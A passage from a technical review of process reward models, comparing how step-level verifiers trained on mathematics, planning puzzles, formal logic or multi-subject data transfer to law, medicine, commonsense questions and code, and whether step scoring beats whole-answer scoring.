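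The missing answer and the missing definitions could both have caused this. A judge that has the correct answer can compare it with the solution's final answer, and should be less likely to reject the steps when the two match. Without the correct answer, the judge must solve a college-level question itself, and it may fault a sound solution when it gets the question wrong. Under the definitions, the judge was supposed to accept steps that were redundant or made only partial progress. Without them, it could mark such steps as errors.

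Zeng and colleagues removed the definitions and the answer key at the same time, so their experiment can't show how much of the damage each removal caused. The difference matters because people can write definitions for legal or ethical reasoning but can't supply a correct answer to a contested question. The definitions themselves also relied on the key, since they classed a step as bad if it contradicted the correct answer.

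A later experiment helps to separate them. In *ReTraceQA*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2026) had language models judge step-by-step solutions to commonsense questions, such as where bees find the materials for honey, both with and without the correct answer. One judge was Llama-3.3-70B, a close successor to the model that Zeng and colleagues used. On average across four sets of questions, it passed 87% of sound solutions whether or not it had the correct answer. But it located the first error in 52% of flawed solutions when it had the answer and only 37% when it didn't.

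A judge without an answer key therefore doesn't necessarily reject everything. The missing definitions may explain much of the drop to 7%, though commonsense questions are also easier to answer unaided. But the key helped a lot in finding errors, which is the purpose of step labels, so labels produced without a key would probably miss more mistakes.

### Finding errors in commonsense reasoning

*ReTraceQA* also tests mathematics PRMs on first-error detection. Molfese and colleagues collected 2,421 solutions from seven small language models, and three annotators marked the first wrong step in each flawed one. The annotators agreed closely on a sample of 100 solutions that all three labelled. Each verifier's F1 score combines the share $a$ of sound solutions that it passes with the share $b$ of flawed solutions in which it finds the exact first error:

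$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

The score is low if either share is low, so a verifier can't do well by passing everything or rejecting everything. The table gives averages over the four question sets.

| Verifier | Sound solutions passed | First error found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five mathematics PRMs, average | 83% | 13% | 21.1 |
| Best mathematics PRM (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B) | 80% | 28% | 40.7 |
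| Eight general models as judges, average | 70% | 49% | 55.0 |
| The same eight with the correct answer | 67% | 60% | 60.8 |

The mathematics PRMs accepted nearly every solution, the opposite problem to that of Zeng's judge without its aids. On one set of questions, a PRM trained on PRM800K accepted 97% of the sound solutions but found the first error in only 9% of the flawed ones.

Calibration may explain some of this. The researchers counted any score above 0.5 as a pass for most of the PRMs, so a PRM could rank commonsense steps sensibly and still pass nearly all of them. Most of the general judges were also much larger than the PRMs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step-level training. The best mathematics PRM, with 7 billion parameters, beat one general judge with 24 billion, which scored 34.7 because it rejected too many sound solutions.

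Depending on the question set, 42% to 62% of the flawed solutions first went wrong by stating something false or unverifiable, 28% to 35% by making a bad inference, and the rest by misreading the question. If mathematics PRMs were good at logic and lacked only facts, they should have found at least the bad inferences. On average they found 13% of all errors, so even if every error they found was a bad inference, they missed more than half of that type.

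### Scoring whether a step follows

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextPRM*, tried to train a verifier on something that all subjects share. Instead of asking mainly whether a step is correct by the standards of its field, their verifier asks whether the step follows sensibly from its context. An ordinary PRM judges step $s_i$ after reading the question $Q$ and the whole solution so far. ContextPRM reads only the question, the previous step and the current one:

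$$\text{ordinary PRM: } (Q, s_1, \ldots, s_i) \qquad\qquad \text{ContextPRM: } (Q, s_{i-1}, s_i).$$

A solution with $k$ steps therefore becomes $k$ separate training examples. With this design, ContextPRM can't detect when step 8 contradicts step 2, because step 2 isn't in the input for step 8.

Zhang and colleagues started from LlamaPRM800K and reused VersaPRM's 84,098 solutions, but had GPT-4o mini relabel them. Under the new criteria, a step is bad if it contains a factual or calculation error, misunderstands the problem, commits a logical fallacy or goes off topic. The new labels put the first error earlier in 43% of the solutions, including 9,112 in which the old judge had found no error. Where the old judge had found an error, the two sets of labels agreed on the first bad step only 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues regard the new labels as more precise, though the disagreement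 shows only how much a "first error" can depend on the judge and its instructions, not which set of labels is better.

In the nine subjects furthest from mathematics, ContextPRM beat majority voting by 6.5 points on average, compared with 2.2 for VersaPRM and about 0.5 for the mathematics PRMs. Zeng and colleagues had reported a gain of 3.31 for VersaPRM, about a point higher, but that difference is much smaller than ContextPRM's 4.3-point lead. ContextPRM also gained 6.3 points with best-of-N. In mathematics, it scored 2.2 points lower than VersaPRM.

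The improvement came from combining the new labels with the new input format. Compared with VersaPRM in the same nine subjects, the labels alone added 0.84 points and the format alone added 1.07, but the two together added 4.3. The researchers argue that the labels and the format have to match, because a label about whether one step follows from another is most useful when the verifier is given exactly those two steps.

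Many of the errors that ContextPRM caught and VersaPRM missed were factual, so ContextPRM does not succeed by ignoring facts. In one solution, a step gave biotin as the vitamin crucial for breaking down fatty acids, when the right answer was riboflavin. The step followed from the one before it but was false. ContextPRM gave it a score of 0.01, and VersaPRM gave it 0.98.

Verifiers can also miss factual mistakes. In one law question, three friends fight a sports fan. One punches the fan, and one of the three hits the fan on the head with a bottle, but the fan doesn't know which. The solution claimed that the fan can't recover damages for the head injury from the friend who threw the punch, because the fan can't prove who swung the bottle. This overlooks the rule that people who act in concert can be liable for each other's conduct. ContextPRM and VersaPRM both gave the step containing this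 mistake a score of 0.98.

Zhang and colleagues also trained versions of ContextPRM on one subject at a time and tested each on all the subjects. The average gains over majority voting were 3.6 points after training on psychology, 3.4 on philosophy, 2.9 on health, 1.7 on physics and 1.2 on history. VersaPRM, trained on all 14 subjects, gained 2.7. This is the best evidence so far that a verifier can apply something it learned in one subject to others, although every version had already trained on PRM800K.

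Zeng and colleagues suggest that training on philosophy and psychology helps more than training on physics and history because the first two are "logic-intensive" and the others are "knowledge-intensive". They seem to have drawn that division after seeing the results, since it classes health as logic-intensive and physics as knowledge-intensive. They also suggest, more convincingly, that physics added less because the starting model had already seen a great deal of mathematics. The amount of training data may also have varied, because they took up to 500 questions per subject and some subjects had fewer.

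### From mathematics to code

Verifiers have transferred better from mathematics to programming. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that PRMs trained on mathematics choose between programs about as well as PRMs trained on code. They built both kinds from Qwen2.5-72B, a large general model, and tested them on four programming benchmarks, using programs written by three models. The mathematics PRM did better than the code PRM in eight of the twelve comparisons, worse in two and equally well in two. Its average gain over majority voting was 2.7 points, compared with 1.8 for the code PRM.

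The largest gain was on LiveCodeBench, with programs written by a 7B model. Majority voting scored 15.6%, the code PRM 18.7% and the mathematics PRM 22.6%. The gains were smaller when stronger models wrote the programs. With the strongest of the three, QwQ-32B-Preview, the mathematics PRM added only 1.1 points on average, although it chose from four candidates instead of eight.

The mathematics PRM probably had better labels. Chen and colleagues built its training set from PRM800K and *Math-Shepherd* and kept only steps where several language models agreed on the location of the error. For the code PRM, language models both wrote and labelled the solutions. The near-tie may therefore be due as much to weak code labels as to strong transfer. There was also no test of the 72B model without step-level training, and a model of that size has already learned a lot about programming.

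Chen and colleagues also looked at what the PRM rewards. Using a measure based on the model's gradients, they found that the mathematics and code solutions it selected resembled each other more than unselected ones did. For example, they report that solutions containing a pause to reconsider got higher scores. Checking one's work is useful in most subjects, and it often goes with correct answers in code. But a verifier that rewards the appearance of care could give a high score to a legal opinion in which the judge reconsiders at length and still applies the wrong rule.

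### Labels from a model's internal signals

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, trained a verifier, RoCo-PRM, without any judgments of correctness. Their labels come from a mixture-of-experts model, a type of language model in which a component called a router sends each piece of text to a few of many specialised sub-networks. The label for step $i$ is

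$$C_i = M_i + H_i - D_i,$$

where $M_i$ measures how much of the router's probability goes to the chosen sub-networks over the whole step, $H_i$ measures the same for the first three tokens, and $D_i$ measures how much it varies within the step. Each quantity is first rescaled within the solution. A high score means that the routing was concentrated and steady, which the researchers found to be weakly associated with better steps. RoCo-PRM learns to predict these scores from the text alone. It then picks out the weakest step in a solution, and the policy rewrites the solution from there.

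Deng and colleagues trained verifiers, each time omitting the training data for one benchmark, and tested each verifier on the omitted benchmark with three policies. Accuracy rose in all twelve cases. The average gain was 2.53 points on each of two mathematics benchmarks, 1.97 on a coding benchmark and 0.87 on MMLU, an older and broader benchmark related to MMLU-Pro.

The small gain on MMLU matters most here because no closely related dataset stayed in the training data. When the researchers left out one mathematics dataset, the other stayed in, and some coding data stayed in for the coding test. The same three policies had gained 2.7 points on MMLU when its training questions were included, so the verifier kept only about a third of its benefit without them, compared with more than half on the mathematics benchmarks. Some of the 0.87-point gain may also come from simply trying again, because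 rewriting from a randomly chosen step raised MMLU scores by about 0.4 points in a separate test.

### Distance or missing knowledge?

Mathematics PRMs might do badly in law because legal reasoning is too unlike their training data, or because they don't know enough law. Zeng and colleagues' results broadly fit the first explanation, with larger gains in physics and chemistry than in history. But it fits less well with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's gains, which were no larger in computer science than in law, and were larger in business than in engineering. The amount of calculation in the questions might explain the gains better than the subject does.

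Some evidence suggests that a verifier's knowledge also matters. LlamaPRM800K gained about twice as much as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM in the nine subjects furthest from mathematics, although it gained less in mathematics. Both were trained on PRM800K, but LlamaPRM800K started from the more general model. A version of VersaPRM built on a mathematics-specialised model also did worse than the one built on Llama. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the specialised model's weaker general knowledge. VersaPRM's smallest gain was in history, even though its training data included history questions.

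But missing knowledge can't be the main reason for the failure in law. LlamaPRM800K gained 0.97 points in law, and further training raised the gain to 7.93. At most 500 of the new questions were about law, too few to teach a small model a legal system. Much of the relevant law must already have been in the Llama model, and training on mathematics hadn't taught the verifier to use it. Missing knowledge also can't explain why training on psychology alone helped in other subjects, or why mathematics PRMs missed so many bad inferences about everyday matters.

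The most likely explanation is that mathematical step labels train a verifier to do the wrong kind of checking. Most mistakes in an algebra solution are visible from the problem and the working, so a verifier can learn to find them without checking whether a claim about the outside world is true. Labels from almost any subject where solutions state facts would give it practice at checking such claims, and it could then use that skill in other subjects, up to the limit of what its base model knows. On this view, transfer depends on how similar the kinds of error are, rather than how similar the subjects are.

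Researchers could have LlamaPRM800K and the untrained Llama model score the same law solutions, once from memory and once with the relevant legal rules provided. If the untrained model did as well from memory as LlamaPRM800K, the mathematical labels would have contributed nothing in law. If LlamaPRM800K improved only slightly when given the rules, its problem would be a failure to check claims rather than a lack of legal knowledge.

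## Does training on formally checked steps produce verifiers that work more widely?

If mathematical labels train verifiers to look for too few kinds of error, training on other problems might add more. VersaPRM's labels covered more subjects, but a language model wrote them and got about a quarter wrong. Formal problems offer exact labels at low cost, because a planner, logic solver or proof checker can grade every step without an annotator, on as many problems as researchers generate. But lawyers and doctors don't write in formal languages, so what a verifier learns from these problems has to carry over to ordinary prose.

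### Step labels from a planner

*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) takes its labels from planning puzzles written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL problem has a starting state, a goal and a list of possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which change the state. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal, so it can stand in for a chain of thought, with one action per step.

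For example, suppose a ferry has just loaded a car at the north dock and must deliver it to the south dock. There is also a dock on an island. The possible next steps earn these rewards:

| Next step | Category | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unload the car at the south dock | Not executable, because the ferry is still in the north | 0 |
| Unload the car at the north dock | Backtracking, because the ferry must load it again | 0.5 |
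| Sail to the island | Suboptimal, because it is a detour | 0.75 |
| Sail to the south dock | Optimal | 1 |

A fifth category, worth 0.25, covers dead ends, from which no plan can reach the goal. The ferry puzzle has none because the ferry can undo any move. In another puzzle, Rooms, an agent must switch off all the lights in a building where each door breaks after one use. Leaving a lit room by its only door leads to a dead end.

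Pisano and Navigli produced 984,974 labelled steps from 14,714 problems in 11 types of puzzle, without using a language model or a graphics processor. In each state, a program samples several actions, including impossible ones, and scores them all. A planner then finds an optimal plan, and the program takes the plan's first action and repeats the process until it reaches the goal. Templates turn the puzzle and the sampled actions into English sentences. The templates guarantee that each sentence matches its formal action, which *LeanPRM* could not guarantee for its prose proofs, but the text is stilted.

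### What planning data added in medicine

Pisano and Navigli trained PRMs on PRM800K or *Math-Shepherd* labels, first alone and then mixed with an equal amount of planning data. They also trained the existing Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B further on planning data. They tested all of these on *MR-Ben* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 5,975 model-written solutions to questions in mathematics, science, medicine, logic and coding. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in each flawed solution. The 828 medical solutions answer multiple-choice exam questions, and 31% of them are sound.

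The table shows scores before and after adding planning data. F1 combines the first two columns as it does in *ReTraceQA*.

| Verifier | First error found, medicine | Sound solutions passed, medicine | F1, medicine | F1, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama with PRM800K | 14.0% → 24.9% | 84.4% → 61.9% | 24.0 → 35.5 | 39.3 → 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math with PRM800K | 15.4% → 23.8% | 53.7% → 40.5% | 23.9 → 30.0 | 47.5 → 53.6 |
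| Qwen2.5-Math with *Math-Shepherd* | 1.1% → 4.7% | 98.8% → 89.5% | 2.1 → 9.0 | 25.8 → 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 14.0% → 16.8% | 73.2% → 64.6% | 23.5 → 26.7 | 55.5 → 56.1 |

Planning data raised F1 in every row, and the Llama verifier improved more in medicine than in mathematics. But the medical scores are still low. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reached 26.7 in medicine, less than half the 55.5 it scored in mathematics without planning data. A verifier that rejected 70% of five-step solutions at random, and marked a random step as the error each time, would score about 19.

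The gains also look smaller as counts. With planning data, the Llama verifier found the first error in 62 more of the flawed medical solutions but wrongly rejected 58 more of the sound ones. It was right about 301 of the 828 solutions, compared with 297 before. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B found the first error in 16 more flawed solutions and wrongly rejected 22 more sound ones. F1 still rose because it is higher when accuracy on flawed and sound solutions is more balanced, and both verifiers had been accepting too many solutions. The Llama verifier's extra rejections were better than chance. If it had guessed at random and rejected as many extra sound solutions, its F1 would have risen to only about 29.

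Some of the improvement may come from more training. The mixed datasets were twice as large as the originals, and Pisano and Navigli did not train a comparison model on the same amount of extra mathematical data. Planning data was a poor substitute for mathematical labels. A Qwen2.5-Math verifier trained on planning alone scored 11.3 in medicine, while one trained on PRM800K alone scored 23.9.

Training on planning data greatly improved a verifier's score on a puzzle left out of that data, but helped little with medical exam answers. In Pisano and Navigli's experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's score on the held-out puzzle, Rooms, rose from 17.3 to 90.3, so the verifier had clearly learned to check plans in general.

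### Do preconditions teach a verifier to question assumptions?

Pisano and Navigli suggest that planning data helps because PDDL makes preconditions explicit. A verifier that has learned to check whether an action is allowed may also check whether an argument's assumptions are justified. They read 100 cases from several benchmarks and concluded that planning-trained verifiers were better at catching solutions that set up the problem wrongly. In one case, a solution to a counting problem assumed without justification that the items had to stay in three fixed groups. The planning-trained verifier's scores fell sharply at that point, while the other verifier's stayed fairly high.

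The 100 cases show that such catches happen, but the paper doesn't report how often, and a verifier that had become stricter about everything would also produce some of them. The medical example also fits the explanation poorly. In it, a solution confuses what RNA is made of with what it does in protein synthesis, a factual error about biology that nothing in a ferry puzzle would help a verifier recognise. A better test would be to remove all the non-executable actions from the planning data and train again. If the gain comes from learning about preconditions, most of it should disappear.

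### Labels from a logic solver and a proof checker

*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* introduces FoVer, a method that uses 40,000 labelled steps, half of which are wrong. Half of all the steps come from logic problems, and the other half come from formal proofs about grade-school word problems.

For the logic problems, the solver Z3 checks whether each step follows from the premises it cites. Suppose the premises are $A \to B$, $B \to C$ and $A$. A model has correctly derived $B$, and its next step concludes $C$ from $B$ and $A \to B$. Z3 looks for a way to make the cited premises true and the conclusion false:

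$$B \land (\neg A \lor B) \land \neg C.$$

This is possible when $B$ is true and $C$ is false, so Z3 labels the step incorrect. $C$ does follow from the full list of premises, but the step cited $A \to B$ when it needed $B \to C$. Checking only the final answer would have missed this error.

For the word problems, the proof checker Isabelle tests one step at a time. The researchers mark all the other steps with the keyword "sorry", which makes Isabelle accept them without proof. Each check takes about three seconds, while Z3 labelled all the logic steps in under ten minutes.

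The researchers trained two general models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on these labels and compared each with the same model before training. This is the control that most studies of verifier transfer lack. Each verifier chose the best of seven solutions, with the following accuracy before and after training:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Logic problems in English | 48.9% → 50.6% | 54.2% → 56.6% |
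| Mathematics | 53.0% → 54.7% | 64.8% → 66.2% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 47.8% → 55.6% | 58.4% → 58.4% |
| Puzzles, such as tracking swapped objects | 74.0% → 80.0% | 69.7% → 70.7% |
| MMLU-Pro without mathematics | 56.8% → 54.8% | 58.0% → 60.4% |

The training clearly carried over from symbols to English. On ProcessBench, the chance that the verifier scored a correct step above an incorrect one rose from 67% to 77% for Llama and from 76% to 86% for Qwen. But results were mixed on the test in the last row of the table, which is the closest to law and medicine. On a sample of 250 questions, Llama's score fell by five questions and Qwen's rose by six, and neither change was statistically significant.

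Stronger models may also have less to gain. On average across five tasks, FoVer training improved the Llama verifier by 5.5 points, but improved one built on the newer Qwen 3 4B by only 0.7.

The researchers think verifiers carry formal training over to prose fairly easily because they only ever output "correct" or "incorrect", whereas a policy trained on symbolic proofs learns to write in symbols. They also found that, as a side effect, the trained Llama verifier gave an intermediate step a score of 0.68 when it harmlessly rounded 5.444… to 5.44, while the untrained one had given it 1.00. Such strictness could be a problem in medicine, where doctors often reason with approximate figures.

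### Planting errors in correct arguments

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, introduce errors into chains of logical steps that a prover has verified. They corrupt one step in each chain and recompute everything after it as if the corrupted step were true. The prover also confirms that the corrupted step doesn't follow from the earlier ones. They then add a natural-language version of each chain to the training data.

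Suppose Ann is an apprentice, all apprentices are members, members pay a fee and guests enter free. In the correct chain, Ann is a member and therefore pays. In the corrupted chain, she is a guest and therefore enters free. The last step there follows validly from a false step, so the verifier has to learn to mark the earlier step as the error. Real arguments often go wrong like this. In the loan example, the sum in step 3 used a limitation period that was already wrong.

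Chi and Wang's verifier transferred weakly to mathematics. The average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 4.1 for the untrained Llama 3.1 8B to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and 19.2 with 20,000, but Pisano and Navigli's verifier built on the same model scored 46.9 after training on PRM800K. Their planning-only verifier scored just 18.4, even though it was built on a mathematics model. FoVer did much better, but half of its training data was about mathematics.

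Results on other subjects were more encouraging. When the verifiers chose the best of eight solutions to non-mathematical MMLU-Pro questions, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 58.4% with Llama and from 40.9% to 45.8% with Qwen 2.5 7B. FoVer had found no clear improvement on this kind of question with the same two models. The planted errors might be better training material, but the studies differed in too many ways to tell. Chi and Wang expect their method to work best where the logic is fairly explicit, and note that their templates cover only some of the errors models make.

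### An independent comparison

In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested FoVer and the planning-trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on 3,595 solutions in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Three annotators looked for the first error in each solution. The table compares average F1 on these solutions with F1 on the mathematics problems in ProcessBench.

| Verifier | Mathematics | Science and logic |
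|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 56.5 | 18.7 |
| FoVer (Qwen 2.5 7B) | 51.5 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with planning data | 73.6 | 28.8 |
| VersaPRM | 51.5 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, a general model used as a judge | 59.3 | 34.5 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash, a general model used as a judge | 83.4 | 63.8 |

FoVer did worse than the PRM800K verifier in mathematics but better outside it, with far fewer training steps. This is some evidence for formal labels, though FoVer also started from a more general model. VersaPRM beat both formally trained verifiers on science and logic despite its noisier labels, so the range of subjects in the training data may matter more than label accuracy. The Qwen3-8B judge, which was not trained as a PRM, did slightly better still.

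Planning data again made the verifier stricter. Averaged over the nine categories, it found 21% of first errors instead of 18%, but passed only 67% of sound solutions instead of 78%. Its F1 rose in eight categories and fell in inductive reasoning, from 33.9 to 25.6. In deductive reasoning, which seems closest to planning, F1 rose by only 1.7 points.

Sun and colleagues also found that the planning-trained verifier missed 72.5% of first errors that involved false outside knowledge, compared with 53.6% of those that contradicted information in the question. This gap would fit a verifier that had learned from planning puzzles to check a step's preconditions against stated facts, but not to check claims about the world. However, planning data may not be the cause, because the much larger Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which was trained without it, showed a similar gap.

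### What these tests leave out

None of these benchmarks includes contested judgments. MR-Ben's medical questions each have one correct option, and any solution that reached a different answer automatically counted as wrong. Zeng, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not suit subjects like the humanities or sociology, where it can be hard to divide the work into separate steps.

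LSR-Ben went further and discarded any solution on which the three annotators still had no majority after two rounds of discussion. It also discarded solutions that reached the wrong answer by reasoning in which the annotators found no fault. Together these rules removed about 15% of the solutions. This is sensible for a benchmark that needs reliable labels, but in law or ethics the discarded cases would be some of the most interesting ones.

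Formal labelling has a similar limit. Pisano and Navigli hope to translate ordinary problems into PDDL automatically, which would let planners label steps in many more subjects. A planner could then reject the claim that the lender is too late to sue, but only if the translation included the rule about part payments.

The translation would also have to specify a goal. Suppose a dying patient's doctor proposes an intensive treatment that would keep the patient in hospital. If the goal is to prolong life, the treatment might be the optimal step and get a reward of 1. If the goal is for the patient to die at home, the same treatment might be a dead end and get 0.25. The planner could calculate either label exactly, but only after being given the goal.

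## Outside mathematics, is scoring each step better than scoring the whole answer?

VersaPRM's gains in law and philosophy were over majority voting. They show that a verifier trained on many subjects is useful, but not that it needed step labels. An ORM trained on the same solutions might have done just as well.

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared scoring each step with scoring the whole answer on exam questions in 14 subjects. Step labels gave discriminative verifiers no advantage, and a generative outcome reward model (ORM), which scores the whole answer, beat every other type tested. But all the questions have answer keys, and the tests measured how well a verifier tells right answers from wrong ones, which is what an ORM learns to do.

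### Four verifiers, one set of solutions

Lee and colleagues trained discriminative and generative versions of the ORM and the PRM. They used PRM800K for mathematics and VersaPRM's training data for the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro. All four verifiers in each experiment started from the same base model. For the main multi-subject results, this was a 14B model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

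The discriminative PRM rates a solution by its lowest step score. The generative PRM writes a critique, marks each step correct or incorrect, stops at the first incorrect one and then gives an overall verdict. The generative ORM writes a critique and ends with "Yes" or "No" to whether the answer is correct. For both generative verifiers, the score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over $M$ critiques of the same solution:

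$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{p_i(\text{Yes})}{p_i(\text{Yes}) + p_i(\text{No})}.$$

$M$ was 16 in mathematics and 10 elsewhere.

The generative ORM still assesses individual steps, because its prompt tells it to verify the solution "step by step". In one of its training examples, a shopper sees a display case about to fall on a stranger and does nothing. The critique goes through the solution's reasons for rejecting several options. It then notes that some jurisdictions may impose a duty to help when helping is safe, but that the common law traditionally doesn't, and accepts the answer. The generative PRM would have had to turn each of these considerations into a verdict on a particular step. Both verifiers therefore assess the steps, but they differ in their labels and in the form of their verdicts.

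In mathematics, the discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, as it had for Lightman and colleagues. With the smallest base model, the ORM did worse than majority voting. Both generative verifiers did better than the discriminative ones, and the generative ORM was slightly ahead of the generative PRM. So even in mathematics, step scoring was better only among verifiers that don't write critiques. These ORMs also had unusually good labels, because Lee and colleagues counted a PRM800K solution as correct only if the human labellers had found no wrong step in it.

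### Results across subjects

For the multi-subject test, five policies each wrote 16 solutions to each of 2,063 MMLU-Pro questions. The table shows how often each verifier's top-rated solution had the right answer.

| Policy | Majority voting | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
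| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% |
| Average | 59.1% | 65.6% | 65.4% | 69.2% | 65.5% |

The two discriminative verifiers differ by 0.2 points on average, or about four questions, so most of VersaPRM's benefit probably came from training on many subjects rather than from having a label on every step. The generative ORM led the next-best verifier by 2.0 to 5.0 points with every policy, and it did not do notably worse than the others in any subject. The same pattern appeared with two other base models.

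Lee and colleagues call the generative PRM uncompetitive, which is fair when there are few candidate solutions. With four per question, it averaged 60.9%, against 62.1% for the discriminative PRM and 64.2% for the generative ORM. With 16, it caught up with the discriminative verifiers, and it passed them with the two policies in the last rows of the table.

The researchers then tested the verifiers trained on MMLU-Pro, without further training, on three other sets of exam questions. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the generative ORM again came first. On MedQA, drawn from medical exams, and LEXam, drawn from 340 law exams, both generative verifiers did significantly better than both discriminative ones. The generative ORM beat the generative PRM on solutions by SmolLM3-3B, and the two were about level on solutions by Gemma-2-9B. The researchers tested only those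 two policies in medicine and law because the other three did badly even compared with random guessing. This is evidence that writing a critique helps in both fields, but only weak evidence that whole-answer labels are better than step labels there.

Generative verifiers also needed less data. When Lee and colleagues trained a separate verifier for each subject, the discriminative ones lost a lot of accuracy compared with their multi-subject versions, while the generative ones lost little and sometimes improved. A field with few labelled cases would probably do better with a generative verifier, whichever kind of label it uses. However, generative verifiers are slower. The generative ORM took 0.0571 seconds per solution, more than 100 times as long as either discriminative verifier.

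### Why step scores may suffer on long solutions

Lee and colleagues attribute the PRMs' poor performance partly to the length of solutions. A PRM has to judge every step, so a longer solution gives it more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a verifier wrongly flags 3% of sound steps, and its errors are independent. It will flag at least one step in 14% of sound five-step solutions ($1 - 0.97^5$), but in 60% of sound 30-step solutions ($1 - 0.97^{30}$). To keep the figure at 14% for 30 steps, it could wrongly flag only about 0.5% of sound steps.

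The researchers also prove a more general version. Let $u_t$ be the true probability that step $t$ is right if all the earlier steps are, and $\hat{u}_t$ the PRM's estimate of it. If the PRM multiplies its estimates over $T$ steps, the errors add up on a logarithmic scale:

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\log \hat{u}_t - \log u_t\right).$$

The proof assumes that the random error per step has an average variance of at least $\sigma^2$. Errors more than $k$ steps apart are uncorrelated, and nearby errors can cancel each other only to a limited extent, $\rho$. If $\sigma^2 > 2k\rho$, then

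$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T,$$

so the expected squared error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1 each, the PRM's estimate for a whole solution is typically off by a factor of about 1.25 after five steps and 1.7 after 30. For a generative PRM, the random variation between critiques adds further error at each step.

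The corresponding theorem for ORMs gives an error bound that doesn't depend on length, but this follows almost directly from assuming that the variance of an ORM's error doesn't grow with length. A 30-page legal opinion may well be harder to judge as a whole than a three-page one. The PRM theorem also concerns multiplied scores, whereas the experiments used the lowest score, and it describes errors in the estimated probability, which don't always change the ranking. If a PRM underrates all 16 solutions to a question by the same factor, it still picks the same solution.

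The experiments partly support the theory. When Lee and colleagues sorted the MMLU-Pro solutions by number of steps, both PRMs got worse relative to the ORMs as solutions grew longer. Across the 14 subjects, the generative PRM's gain over majority voting tended to be smaller where solutions were longer on average, with a correlation of −0.61. The correlation was only −0.06 for the discriminative PRM, and it was positive for the ORMs, at 0.32 and 0.40. With only 14 subjects, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 in size to be distinguishable from chance, and only the generative PRM's does.

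### Right answers after wrong steps

Long solutions also give a policy more room to make a mistake and recover from it. PRM training usually leaves out everything after the first wrong step, on the assumption that nothing built on an error can be right, so the PRM is never trained on a successful correction.

About 520 of the ProcessBench solutions (15.3%) contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. Both PRMs were particularly bad at recognising that these answers were right. With a larger base model, the ORMs improved on these cases and the PRMs got worse, possibly because a stronger model learns the rule about first errors more thoroughly.

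An ORM could do well here by memorizing the answers to familiar problems. Lee and colleagues tested this by replacing the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions and leaving the final step unchanged. The ORMs' performance dropped sharply, and the larger model's dropped more, so they were relying on the intermediate steps as well as the answer.

But a PRM is sometimes right to reject these solutions. Lee and colleagues include every solution with a wrong step and a right answer, whether the policy corrected its mistake or the mistake happened not to affect the answer. If a legal opinion misstates the limitation period but reaches the right conclusion for another reason, a lawyer would want to know about the misstatement. Best-of-N accuracy counts a PRM's rejection of that opinion as a mistake. It would be more useful to test whether PRMs can learn to accept solutions with corrected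 errors and reject those with uncorrected ones.

### Noisy labels and missing long solutions

The other cause Lee and colleagues propose is noise in VersaPRM's step labels, which a model wrote. An ORM avoids this problem because its labels come from the answer key.

To measure the effect of bad labels, the researchers returned to mathematics and flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K, varying both the share of solutions affected and the chance of flipping each step. The discriminative PRM was highly sensitive to this noise, while the generative PRM was less affected. Random flips are a mild test, however. A language model that gets a rule of evidence wrong will mislabel every step that uses the rule, and a verifier can learn that mistake.

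The generative PRM had a different problem, caused by how the researchers made its training critiques. They had QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, write four critiques of each solution and kept only those that agreed with the existing labels. An ORM critique only had to reach the right overall verdict, while a PRM critique had to match every step label up to the first error. If a critic had an independent 95% chance of matching each label, its critique of a sound five-step solution would be kept 77% of the time, but only 21% of the time for a sound 30-step solution.

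As a result, 51% of the ORM's critiques survived but only 28% of the PRM's, leaving 171,780 training examples for the ORM and 94,156 for the PRM. The surviving critiques were mostly about short solutions. Lee and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which is larger when two distributions are further apart, to compare the lengths of the training and test solutions. The distance rose from 0.20 before filtering to 0.53 for the ORM's training set and 3.08 for the PRM's. The generative PRM also tended to gain less over majority voting in subjects where the lengths differed more.

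This explains more in engineering than in law. The mismatch for the generative PRM was 12.7 in engineering and 6.9 in chemistry, but only 1.3 in law, 1.0 in health and 0.6 in history. If length were the main problem, a generative PRM should have relatively little trouble in subjects that involve less calculation.

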